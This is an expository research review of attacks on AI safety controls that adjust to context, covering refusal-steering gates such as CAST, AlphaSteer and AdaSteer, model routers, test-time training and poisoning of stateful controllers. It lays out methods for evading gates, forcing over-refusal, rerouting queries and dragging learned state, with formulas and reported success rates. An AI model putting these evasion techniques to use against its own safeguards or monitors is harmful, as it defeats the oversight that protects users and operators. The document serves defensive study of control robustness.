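# Attacks on AI controls that adjust themselves from the current context

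## How self-adjusting controls work and who can attack them

A self-adjusting control is a component of an AI system that changes a model's behavior according to the text the model is processing. A fixed control applies the same change to every input. Developers use self-adjusting controls to make a language model refuse dangerous requests, to choose which of several models should answer a question, and to adapt a model's weights to an unfamiliar task.

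A chat service might strengthen refusal when a prompt looks dangerous. A small component compares each incoming prompt with dangerous prompts that the developers collected earlier, and pushes the model toward declining when the match is close. Someone who asks for a bread recipe notices no difference. An attacker who wants instructions that the service should withhold can try to argue the model into answering, or can rewrite the request until it no longer resembles the dangerous examples. Rewriting the request may leave the model's own readiness to refuse unchanged, but it removes the added push, because the control sets its strength from text that the attacker wrote.

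### What a control can change

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different activations, and activation steering uses such differences. A developer runs the model on contrasting examples, such as refusals and compliant replies, and computes a vector that points from one behavior toward the other. Adding that vector to the activations during use shifts the model's behavior without changing its weights. If the vector makes the model more likely to decline a request, its direction is called a refusal direction.

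A gate is a test that determines whether the system adds the vector, or how much of it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple on-off gate. It computes a second vector from harmful and harmless prompts, and adds the refusal vector only when a prompt's activations match that second vector closely enough to cross a threshold. Later gates vary the amount of steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier for each layer that scores every token from 0 to 1, then steers each token in proportion to its score. The nearest match to the chat service above is AdaSteer, described in *PatchBench* (2026). It sets a refusal strength for each prompt, along with a second strength that offsets the refusal push on benign prompts.

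Other controls act on the weights. In test-time training, the model trains for a few steps on the query, or on a few related examples, before it answers. To save memory, many systems train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the main model unchanged. According to *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), standard practice is to reset the model after it answers. A router scores how hard a query looks and sends hard queries to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one, without changing activations or weights.

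Such controls have reached commercial products. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests that target the development of frontier language models. According to the original documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which usually means an adapter. Anthropic would not notify users, and it expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected. By June 11, two days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the card's changelog recorded a replacement, a visible switch to a less capable model. The replacement also adjusts itself, since automated classifiers examine each request and trigger the switch.

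### One notation for all of them

Two equations cover every case in what follows:

$$u_t = g(c_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, c_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps, usually requests. The context $c_t$ is everything the controller takes in at that step: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and feedback. The stored state $s_t$ is what the controller has kept from earlier steps. The controller's rule $g$ uses the context and stored state to compute the control signal $u_t$, which might be a steering strength, a choice of model, a weight update or a stored rule to apply. The second rule, $U$, updates the stored state based on the latest input.

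| Kind of control | Control signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $u_t = u$, the same for every input | A steering vector added to every prompt at constant strength |
| Stateless | $u_t = g(c_t)$, with nothing carried over | The on-off refusal gate of Lee and colleagues |
| Stateful | $u_t = g(c_t, s_t)$, where earlier inputs have shaped $s_t$ | A router whose operator retrains it on its own past decisions |

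A fixed control can still make a model easier to attack. In the experiments of *Steering Externalities* (2026), the attacker could send prompts and see the answers but had no access to the steering vector, which stayed the same throughout. The developer's steering raised the risk of jailbreaks even when its purpose was benign, such as making the model more willing to answer harmless questions.

The retrained router differs because an attacker's text can still affect it after the request ends. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker who systematically injects queries, and observes or influences where the router sends them, may be able to bias later retraining.

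Some stateless systems look stateful. Test-time training with a reset changes the weights, but it counts as stateless because every request starts from the same weights. It becomes stateful when the operator keeps the updated weights for the next request. A controller with no memory can also react to something the user wrote twenty turns ago, because earlier messages remain part of $c_t$. Anthropic's model switching depends on both a stored setting and earlier messages, as *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. After a switch, the conversation stays with the less capable model unless the user changes it back. Changing it back may set off the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

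### Why controls depend on the context, and what that gives away

Developers accept this dependence because fixed interventions have many unwanted side effects. When Lee and colleagues applied a refusal vector to every prompt, a small Qwen chat model declined to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, a Qwen 1.5 Chat model's refusals of harmful test prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 2.2%.

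A gate can also make the intervention more effective, because a developer who spares ordinary text can steer harder elsewhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods under the same limit on how much general ability the model could lose. On Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), a standard steering method cut the toxicity of the model's output from 25.5% to 13.7%, and the same method with their gate cut it to 8.6%.

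How finely the controller distinguishes between requests also matters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier to recognize more kinds of benign request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related downgrades by about 85% in the company's own tests.

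The cost of all this is visible in the notation. With a fixed control, nothing that anyone types can move $u$. Once $u_t$ depends on $c_t$, whoever writes part of the context supplies part of the controller's input. A stateful control extends that influence forward in time. Substituting the second equation into the first, one step later, gives

$$u_{t+1} = g(c_{t+1},\, U(s_t, c_t))$$

and the attacker's text, inside $c_t$, now bears on a signal computed for a request that somebody else may have written in full.

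An attacker who can influence the controller still does not fully control it. To get harmful output, the attacker needs text that conveys the request to the model without triggering the controller, and a disguise that gets past the controller may also obscure the request from the model. The operator can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin makes disguise harder, but it also makes blocks easier to trigger, which helps an attacker who wants the service to refuse people. Any claim that a control is robust therefore has to specify which attack it is robust against.

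### The threat model

Four things describe an attacker here: the text they can write, what they know, how far the effect reaches, and what they want.

In a direct prompting attack, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term, the attacker is the system's primary user. One type is direct prompt injection, in which the user adds instructions to the higher-trust ones written by the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who alters a web page, an email or another outside source that the system will take in. Attackers can also poison the system by supplying feedback, queries that get logged or other material it learns from, in order to make it learn the wrong thing.

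These definitions come from attacks on models and must be broadened somewhat to cover attacks on controls. Text aimed at a controller need not contain an instruction. It only has to push a classifier's score over its threshold. Deployed products already have a channel for such text. Anthropic's checks on Fable models cover memory, connected services, search results and files as well as the user's message, and Anthropic tells users that content they never typed can therefore trigger a block. The company mentions this to explain puzzling blocks and reports no attack of this kind, but whoever writes a web page that Claude retrieves does contribute to the controller's input.

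Instructions may do little against a controller. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) prefaced queries with a plain request to treat them as complex, and found that this did not work well. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* still treats such requests as a real threat, and recommends that routing depend on trusted settings from the application and not on raw user text. The two positions are probably compatible, because the routers that Shafran and colleagues attacked compute a difficulty score, whereas a general-purpose language model used as a router is designed to follow instructions.

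Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it in full, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can observe. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Shafran and colleagues tested white-box attacks and also black-box attacks, which they developed on a substitute router and then used on the target. Partial knowledge can be enough for an attack to succeed often: in *RerouteGuard* (2026), gray-box attacks on two of four routers succeeded close to 90% of the time. NIST classes attackers who know the defense and design around it as white-box, and notes that white-box tests rest on very strong assumptions and serve mainly to probe the worst case. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but it is poor evidence that a stranger with an ordinary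 account could find it.

**Reach.** The effect of an attack may end with a single answer, last for a conversation, or carry over to other people. It can carry over only if the control keeps state that is shared between users. There are older real examples, which NIST attributes to the risks of learning online. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in under 24 hours, and it went offline. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would pass. Neither system steered a large language model, but both had an update rule $U$ that accepted input from strangers.

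The familiar goal of an attack is harmful output. Another is over-refusal, making the service decline legitimate requests, perhaps from a competitor or a particular group. This can waste the victim's money as well as their time, because Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any output.

An attacker may also push queries toward the strong, expensive model just to run up the operator's bill. Shafran and colleagues describe arbitrage, a version in which the attacker profits. Suppose an application charges $X$ per query, while direct use of the strong model costs $Y$, with $Y > X$. This price makes sense only if the application's router sends most queries to the weak, cheap model. A customer who can force the strong model every time gains $Y - X$ on each query, at the application's expense. *RerouteGuard* adds the reverse attack, which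 sends queries to the weak model to make the answers worse.

### A jailbreak and an attack on the control

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and uses the word both for getting around the model's training and for tricking the classifiers that monitor it. One term is enough for a company deciding how urgently to respond, but asking whether self-adjustment creates a weakness requires separating attacks on the model from attacks on the control. In this section, an ordinary jailbreak acts on the model and leaves the control's behavior unchanged. An attack on the control changes what the controller does, by moving $u_t$ or by corrupting $s_t$.

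Shafran and colleagues make a similar distinction for routers, treating their robustness as separate from that of the models behind them. Their cost attack can succeed even when every answer is correct and harmless, because its aim is to send queries to the wrong model. Attacks on routers and attacks on models can also help each other. If a system sends suspicious requests to a model trained to handle them, diverting a request away from that model could make an ordinary jailbreak easier. Shafran and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for later work.

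A success rate alone doesn't show whether an attack defeated the control or the model. Showing that it works on the control requires running the same inputs with the control on and with it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disguised harmful prompts succeed 60% of the time against a service with a refusal gate. If they succeed 95% of the time with the gate off, the gate still stops many of them, and much of the disguise's success comes from its effect on the model. If they still succeed 60% of the time, the gate isn't reducing their success at all. Running the same comparison on the undisguised prompts shows whether the disguise made the gate ineffective or the gate was already ineffective. Even then, the gate may have fired at full strength and the model may have answered anyway, which experimenters can check by recording $u_t$ along with the output.

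When the control itself does the damage, the comparison is reversed. Antonelli and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 50 harmful requests. Without any weight update, the plain requests succeeded 2% of the time, and an established jailbreak (an adversarial template with an optimized suffix) raised this to 68%. They then let the model update its weights on a few examples supplied by the attacker, and the same jailbreak succeeded nearly every time. Only the rise from 68% is evidence about the control, because the rise from 2% to 68% came from ordinary jailbreaking.

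Those percentages are a particular kind of attack success rate. The plain attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Antonelli and colleagues sampled ten answers to every request and also reported ASR@10, which counts a request as a success if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Their reason is that a single harmful answer is already a safety failure, and an attacker can usually ask again. The choice makes a large difference to the number. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, ASR would be 5% and ASR@10 would be

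$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

In practice, answers to the same request are not independent, so no formula converts one measure into the other, and papers can be soundly compared only when they use the same measure. The attacker's goal also varies between papers. In work on routers, an attack usually counts as successful if the query reached the model the attacker wanted, whatever the answer contained.

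In most of these experiments, another language model judges which answers are harmful. Weight updates make this judging harder, because a model that has trained on a single prompt may produce broken text that a standard judge misclassifies as compliance. Antonelli and colleagues found that this error inflated ASR by up to 13 percentage points, and they counted broken answers as safe.

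## Theory: what an attacker can force in principle

Theory can show the limits of an attack without anyone running it. For a stateless gate, geometry determines which activations leave the gate inactive. For a stateful control, the update rule determines how far a given number of hostile inputs can move the stored state. Both kinds of result depend on assumptions about what the attacker can choose and see, and several of those assumptions fit language models poorly.

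### How CAST decides whether to steer

Lee and colleagues call their on-off refusal gate conditional activation steering, or CAST. Let $h$ be the model's activation at the layer where the gate operates, $v$ the refusal vector, and $q$ the condition vector, a direction meant to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. CAST projects $h$ onto $q$ and computes the cosine similarity between $h$ and that projection. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Since the projection always lies along $q$, the calculation reduces to

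$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|h \cdot q|}{\|h\|\,\|q\|}$$

The score runs from 0, when $h$ is at right angles to $q$, to 1, when the two lie on the same line. If the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the system replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Otherwise it leaves $h$ unchanged. Lee and colleagues try many combinations to choose the threshold, the layer, and whether to steer above or below the threshold. They include this last choice because at some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. They also pass the projection through a squashing function, which bends the boundary but does not remove it.

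In these models, the gate reduces an activation's thousands of coordinates to one score. Because the score is a proportion, an attacker can in principle lower it by adding unrelated material, without removing whatever made the request look harmful. As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let the condition vector be $q = (1, 0)$ and the threshold be $\theta = 0.5$. An activation of $(3, 4)$ scores $3/5 = 0.6$, so the system steers. An activation of $(3, 6)$ scores about 0.45, so the system does not steer, even though the component along the condition vector is still 3.

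### How AlphaSteer scales its correction

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a pair of matrices. They collect activations from many benign prompts and work out which directions those activations use. A projection matrix $P$ removes these directions from any activation and keeps the rest, so that $Ph$ is close to zero for a benign prompt. They then fit another matrix, $\tilde\Delta$, to harmful prompts, so that $\tilde\Delta P h$ comes out close to the refusal vector. During use, the activation becomes

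$$h' = h + \lambda \tilde\Delta P h$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The correction grows and shrinks in proportion to whatever part of $h$ survives the projection.

Suppose again that activations have two coordinates, and that benign prompts use only the first. $P$ then keeps only the second. For $h = (3, 4)$, the surviving part is $(0, 4)$. If an attacker rewords the request and the activation moves to $(5, 0.5)$, the surviving part is $(0, 0.5)$, which is one eighth as large. Because $\tilde\Delta$ acts linearly, the correction also shrinks to one eighth of its size. The length of the full activation is about 5 in both cases.

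The padding that worked against CAST has no effect here, because $(30, 4)$ receives the same correction as $(3, 4)$. The attacker has to reduce the part of the activation that benign prompts do not use. Even then, the model may still refuse, because an eighth of the push may be enough when added to its trained tendency to refuse.

With enough benign prompts, nearly every direction gets some use, so a strict $P$ that kept only completely unused directions would keep almost nothing. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank directions by how much benign prompts use them and treat the lowest $p$% as unused, and $P$ keeps only those. Raising $p$ leaves fewer directions in which a disguised request could escape correction, but it also disturbs ordinary text more, because ordinary text uses the added directions more than the ones already kept.

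Gates also make the opposite error and treat harmless prompts as harmful. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, the gated models scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, while the same models without steering had scored between 44% and 96%. They attribute this to the gate classifying mathematics problems as malicious. Lee and colleagues had found few refusals of harmless prompts in their tests, so the rate of this error seems to depend heavily on how the developer calibrates the gate and which texts it later receives. Causing over-refusal is easier for an attacker than evading the gate, since the text needn't convey any request to the model.

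### The blind-region argument

Some defenses decide whether to intervene by comparing an activation at a single layer with a benign reference, such as a cone around some direction or a subspace like the one AlphaSteer discards. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that all such defenses are "structurally blind" to attacks that place the activation inside the reference. Mitra holds that checking again at every generated token does not help, because a context an attacker built to look benign from the start will continue to look benign.

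Part of this is true by definition. If $B$ is the set of activations for which the gate does nothing, then an activation in $B$ triggers no intervention. $B$ cannot be empty, because it contains the activations of benign prompts, which the developer built the gate to leave alone. The same reasoning applies to every detector that ever lets anything through, including gates that combine several layers and the remedy that Mitra proposes, a classifier applied to the model's activations during the first few generated tokens. So the argument gives no reason to think activation gates are weaker than other detectors.

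An attack requires more than a nonempty $B$. Let $X$ be the set of texts that would draw the harmful answer from the model without steering, and let $h(x)$ be the activation that text $x$ produces. Text alone defeats the gate only if

$$\{x \in X : h(x) \in B\} \neq \varnothing$$

The definition guarantees that harmless texts land in $B$. It guarantees nothing about texts in $X$.

To fill this gap, Mitra's proof sketch relies on prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues from what looks like a decision to comply. The sketch cites an earlier proposition in the same paper that prefilled prompts produce activations the gate classes as benign. That proposition rests on the paper's measurements. In a note added in November 2026, Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported,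 including the prefilling finding. Mitra also wrote that the theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments. This is correct for the part that follows from the definition, but the proof sketch as written needs the proposition to show that any attack reaches $B$.

The sketch has another gap, which better measurements would not close. Mitra allows for two ways in which AlphaSteer could fail. Prefilling might move the activation into the benign subspace, or it might move the activation further out, where $\tilde\Delta$ produces a badly aimed correction. According to the sketch, the gate stays inactive either way. But in the second case, $Ph$ is large and the system does intervene, only ineffectively. That would be a real weakness in how $\tilde\Delta$ generalizes to unfamiliar attacks, but not a blind region.

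Mitra's picture of CAST also differs from the published method, though the definitional point still holds. In its basic form, CAST steers when similarity to the condition vector is high, so $B$ is the outside of a cone rather than the inside of a benign cone.

It is hard to settle in theory whether harmful text can reach $B$, because an attacker chooses words, not activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely gives a model an activation that no prompt could have produced. Writing a dangerous activation directly into a model therefore doesn't show that a user could produce it with a prompt. But the theorem does little to protect gates, because it rules out only exact matches and does not limit how close a prompt can come. An attacker facing CAST only has to get on the right side of a threshold, and one facing AlphaSteer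 only has to make $Ph$ small.

A gate that works on the model's own activations should be harder to evade than a keyword filter. If the model represented the harmfulness of a request only along the direction that the gate tests, an attacker could not evade the gate without losing the request's meaning. But CAST compares activations with a single direction, and Sheng and colleagues build AlphaSteer from the activation at each prompt's last token. The model uses every coordinate, at every layer and every position in the text, so the meaning could survive in many places that the gate does not test. Only experiments on particular gates and models can show how often this happens.

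### Dragging a running average

A stateful control gives the attacker another option, which is to move the boundary instead of slipping past it. Suppose the stored state $s_t$ is a running center, an average of the activations of recent normal traffic, and the system rejects any input whose activation lies further than $r$ from it. Suppose also that the system updates the center with every input it accepts:

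$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\,(h_t - s_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation of the latest input and $\eta$ is the update rate. An attacker who wants a distant harmful prompt to pass as normal can submit inputs that are just barely acceptable, each at distance $r$ from the current center in the direction of that prompt. Each input moves the center by $\eta r$. The acceptance region moves with it, so the next input can lie further out. With $\eta = 0.05$, 20 inputs move the center by $r$. A harmful prompt that starts $1.5r$ from the center becomes acceptable after 10 inputs.

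A plain average over all past data is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If the average already contains $n$ honest points, the attacker's $k$th point has a weight of $1/(n+k)$, and $i$ points together move the center by

$$r \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \approx r \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Setting this equal to $r$ gives $i = n(e - 1)$, or about 1,718 points when $n = 1{,}000$.

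In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derived both growth laws for this kind of detector, which network administrators use to flag unusual web requests. They also proved that an attacker's best strategy under these two rules is to place each point at the edge of the acceptance region, in line with the target. The table below applies their formulas to three settings.

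| Distance moved | Fixed rate of 0.05 | Fixed rate of 0.001 | Plain average, 1,000 earlier points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 20 points | 1,000 points | about 1,718 points |
| $2r$ | 40 points | 2,000 points | about 6,389 points |
| $3r$ | 60 points | 3,000 points | about 19,086 points |

Most of the gap between 20 and 1,718 comes from the length of the memory. A rate of 0.05 gives the center an effective memory of about 20 points. A rate of 0.001 gives it a memory of about 1,000 points, and the attacker then needs 1,000 points to move the center by $r$, which is fairly close to the 1,718 needed with the plain average. The plain average has a large advantage only over longer distances, because the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with distance, instead of linearly as it does with a fixed rate. A serious drawback of the plain average is that, as data accumulate, the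 center also responds more and more slowly to the legitimate changes it is meant to follow.

Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that replaces the stored point nearest to the new one, to keep the stored data diverse. The attacker's progress remained linear, and it became faster as the number of dimensions rose, until it was faster than progress against the simpler rule. This is discouraging for activations with thousands of coordinates, although extra dimensions stop helping the attacker once they outnumber the stored points.

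Kloft and Laskov also ran the attack on recorded web traffic, starting from 250 ordinary requests and using 20 real exploits as targets. An attacker who supplied all the new data had to overwrite at most 35% of the initial number of points. The attacker had to send valid web requests, so they could not choose arbitrary points in the detector's mathematical space. Finding the request that best matches a desired point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests, and the attack progressed at about half the rate that the formula gives for a fixed memory, which they attributed to the approximation. Attacks on a language model's activations face the same obstacle, and the difficulty of turning a desired activation into text may likewise slow a poisoning attack without stopping it.

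### When most of the data is honest

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In a service with other users, honest inputs pull the center back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the inputs and $D$ the distance the center has moved, measured in units of $r$. An attack point pushes the center outward by $\eta$, and an honest point pulls it back by $\eta D$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1 - \nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

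$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the center by about $0.053r$ on average, and one with 20% can move it by $0.25r$. Moving it by a full $r$ takes half of all traffic. The update rate affects how quickly the center approaches its limit but not the limit itself, so a longer attack can't move the center past that limit on average.

This is the most reassuring result in the theory of stateful controls, but it applies to the center's average position. The center also moves at random, though less so with a longer memory. For a memory of 20 points and an attacker with 5% of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about $0.17r$, three times the average shift. An attacker who can keep trying might wait for a favorable moment.

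The derivation also assumes that the system accepts every honest input. In reality, once the center has moved far enough, some honest inputs fall outside the acceptance region and stop pulling it back, and the attack can then accelerate. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms. If the share of honest inputs that the system rejects rises above a limit $\phi$, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. With this safeguard the expected displacement stays below

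$$\frac{\nu + \phi(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\phi)}$$

For $\nu = 5\%$ and $\phi = 0.5\%$, the ceiling rises only from $0.053r$ to $0.058r$. The safeguard requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, which requires a set of inputs that the operator knows to be honest.

Low ceilings protect a system only if the harmful inputs lie well outside the boundary. In the web traffic, the 20 kinds of exploit typically lay only $0.06r$ to $0.18r$ beyond it, so the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A simulated attack matched the formula's predicted threshold of 15.2% for one exploit, failing with 14% of the traffic and succeeding with 16%. On a language model, an attacker could first reword a harmful request until it lies just outside the boundary, then use poisoning to shift the center the small remaining distance.

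The attacker's share has to be measured against the data behind one particular stored state. If a company keeps a single center for a busy public service, an attacker would need a great many accounts to supply 5% of the traffic. If it keeps a separate center for each customer, an outsider whose web pages make up much of what a small customer's assistant retrieves could supply far more than 5% of the data behind that customer's center. As $\nu$ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the linear growth in the table returns.

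### Controllers that learn from feedback

Some controllers learn from feedback on their own choices, and the standard mathematical model for this is the bandit. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, and observes a reward only for the arm it chose. It must split its choices between trying arms it knows little about and using the one that has done best so far. A router that learned from user ratings which model should answer would be solving a bandit problem. An algorithm's regret is how much less reward it earns than it would by choosing the best arm every time.

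*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that someone who can alter the rewards can take over two popular bandit algorithms with small changes in total. The attacker picks a target arm, which may be the worst one. Whenever the algorithm tries a different arm, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the arm's average below the target's. The attacker never alters the target's own rewards. A good bandit algorithm soon stops trying arms that look bad, so the attacker rarely needs to interfere. Over $T$ rounds, the total alteration grows only in proportion to $\log T$, while the algorithm chooses the target in almost every round.

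In a simulation with two arms, Jun and colleagues attacked an algorithm that usually picks the arm with the best average reward and occasionally picks one at random. It chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. They also attacked UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the average of any arm it has seldom tried. UCB chose the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) later reduced the total change an attacker must make to UCB's rewards over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$, and proved a lower bound close to that amount.

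These attackers see each choice and its true reward, and can change the reward by any amount before the algorithm receives it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. A realistic attacker instead registers fake accounts and adds fake ratings, which must stay within the permitted scale. But this attacker has one advantage over the others, because a fake account can rate any option, including one that the system did not just choose.

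The weaker attacker can still succeed. Suppose an option has 100 genuine ratings that average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacker can lower the average to 2.5 by adding 100 fake ratings of 1. Zeng and colleagues proved that once an option has enough ratings and a low enough average, UCB is very unlikely to try it again before the end of the $T$ rounds. The number of ratings needed is of the order of $\log T$, so the attacker can act early, when there are few genuine ratings to outweigh. As $T$ grows, the fake ratings become a vanishing fraction of the total, even if the attacker can add only small batches at intervals. The proof assumes that the lowest permitted rating is well below the target's true average, because otherwise the attacker could not make the rivals look worse than the target.

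A different algorithm can resist much of this. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied an attacker with a total budget $C$ and rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the largest change to any arm's reward counts against that budget. Standard algorithms are fragile because they base most of their decisions on a short early phase. If an attacker corrupts roughly the first $\log T$ rounds, an algorithm that discards poor arms may discard the best one and never try it again.

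Their algorithm runs many copies of such a procedure in parallel and picks one at random in each round, choosing some copies often and others very rarely. A copy picked in one round out of 128 receives on average 1/128 of the corruption, which is less than one unit of a budget of 100. Rarely used copies learn slowly but reliably, and when one of them discards an arm, every faster copy discards it too. Regret then grows roughly in proportion to $C$, and the operator does not need to know $C$ in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any algorithm whose regret on clean data grows only logarithmically will lose an amount proportional to $C$ under some attacks.

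This is consistent with the attacks of Jun and colleagues, because the two attackers see different things. In the robust setting, the attacker must fix the changes for every arm before the algorithm makes its random choice. Jun and colleagues' attacker makes changes after seeing which arm the algorithm chose. The protection comes from randomness that the attacker cannot observe, so a deterministic algorithm does not have it. For a router that learns from ratings, the protection therefore depends on whether users can tell which model answered them. A user who knows can tailor each dishonest rating to that model, as Jun and colleagues' attacker does.

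A developer tuning a steering strength chooses from a continuous range instead of a short list. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layered method to such ranges, provided that the reward changes gradually as the setting changes. Whether user satisfaction meets this condition has to be tested, since a small increase in steering strength might turn an answer into a refusal and make the rating fall abruptly. The paper's layered algorithm also requires that the attacker not know the current choice.

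### Which assumptions fit language models

It fits best to assume that attackers can add data but cannot edit what others have supplied. Kloft and Laskov, as well as Zeng and colleagues, describe attackers with this kind of access, which anyone has who sends queries to a service, rates its answers or publishes a page that it retrieves. The attacker described by Jun and colleagues would have to be an insider or break into the system that carries feedback to the controller. Jun and colleagues had a break-in in mind, since large services often use separate modules to choose an option, collect the reward and update the algorithm.

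The assumption about the attacker's knowledge fits language models less well. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the exact center at every step, arguing that anyone who can watch the same network traffic can reconstruct it. Users of a hosted language model can't see its activations or the stored center. With an open model, an attacker can compute the activation of any text, but still doesn't know what other users have sent. The figure of 20 points is therefore a white-box worst case. An attacker without this knowledge would probably waste many points, because the system would reject some and others would push in the wrong direction.

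Honest data is also less stable than the theorems require. The ceiling of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ holds because honest inputs keep pulling the center toward the same place. But the topics people ask a language model about change from week to week, and when honest traffic moves in the attacker's direction, the center follows. The bandit results similarly assume that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. For a router, the better model depends on the question, so a guarantee about one best arm does not directly apply.

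Even where its assumptions hold, the robust bandit theorem only bounds regret, which is the wrong measure for many safety purposes. Low regret means that bad choices are rare enough to have little effect on the average, which is acceptable in advertising. But if the worse arm is a steering strength at which the model gives dangerous instructions, the attacker may need the algorithm to choose it only a few times, and an algorithm with very low regret can still do that.

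The results also depend on the form of the update. An average gives each input a small, known weight, so we can calculate how many points an attack needs. Test-time training changes the model's weights by gradient steps, and we cannot tell from the size of a step how much the model's behavior will change. A stored rule is even less like an average. If an agent saves an instruction and applies it to later tasks, the instruction has its full effect immediately, however many honest entries are in the same memory. For such controls, the drift formulas set no minimum on the number of hostile inputs, and one may be enough.

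## Experiments on controls that react to a single prompt

A stateless control keeps no information between requests, so an attacker has to mislead it within a single prompt. Researchers have run such attacks on steering methods that adjust to each prompt and on routers that choose which model answers.

### How AdaSteer sets its two strengths

AdaSteer rests on an observation about successful jailbreaks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, collected harmful prompts that a model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, and subtracted one average activation from the other to get a refusal direction, $d_R$. The further a jailbreak lay from the refused prompts along this direction, the harder they had to push before the model declined. The relationship was almost linear, so they fitted a line to it:

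$$\lambda_r = w_r\,(h - \mu)\cdot d_R + b_r$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token, and $\mu$ is the average activation of the harmful prompts that the model answered. The refusal strength $\lambda_r$ increases with a prompt's distance from the refused examples.

Some harmless prompts also lie far from the refused examples and would get a strong push toward refusal. To protect them, Zhao and colleagues compute another direction, $d_H$, which points from answered harmful prompts toward answered benign ones. Another fitted line gives a compliance strength, $\lambda_c$, which rises as a prompt looks more benign. The activation then becomes

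$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H$$

where $v_R$ is the refusal direction itself and $v_H$ is the part of $d_H$ that lies along it. Because both vectors lie on the same line, AdaSteer in effect makes one net push, toward refusal or away from it.

An attacker could try to lower $\lambda_r$ by moving the prompt toward the refused examples, but the model is more likely to refuse such prompts anyway. Raising $\lambda_c$ looks more promising, because if a harmful request resembled benign ones along $d_H$, the compliance push might outweigh the refusal push and make the model easier to jailbreak than it is without steering. *Steering Externalities* found this kind of side effect with fixed vectors. AdaSteer limits the risk by reserving the strongest compliance push for prompts that look benign.

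### Controls that generate the vector itself

AdaSteer adjusts the strength of vectors that the developer computed in advance. Other methods generate a new vector for each input, as *Learning to Steer* (2025) does for models that take images as well as text. It first builds a vector for each input by contrasting prompts that bring out opposite behaviors. Because this is impractical in everyday use, it then trains a small auxiliary network to predict the vector from the activation at the last prompt token.

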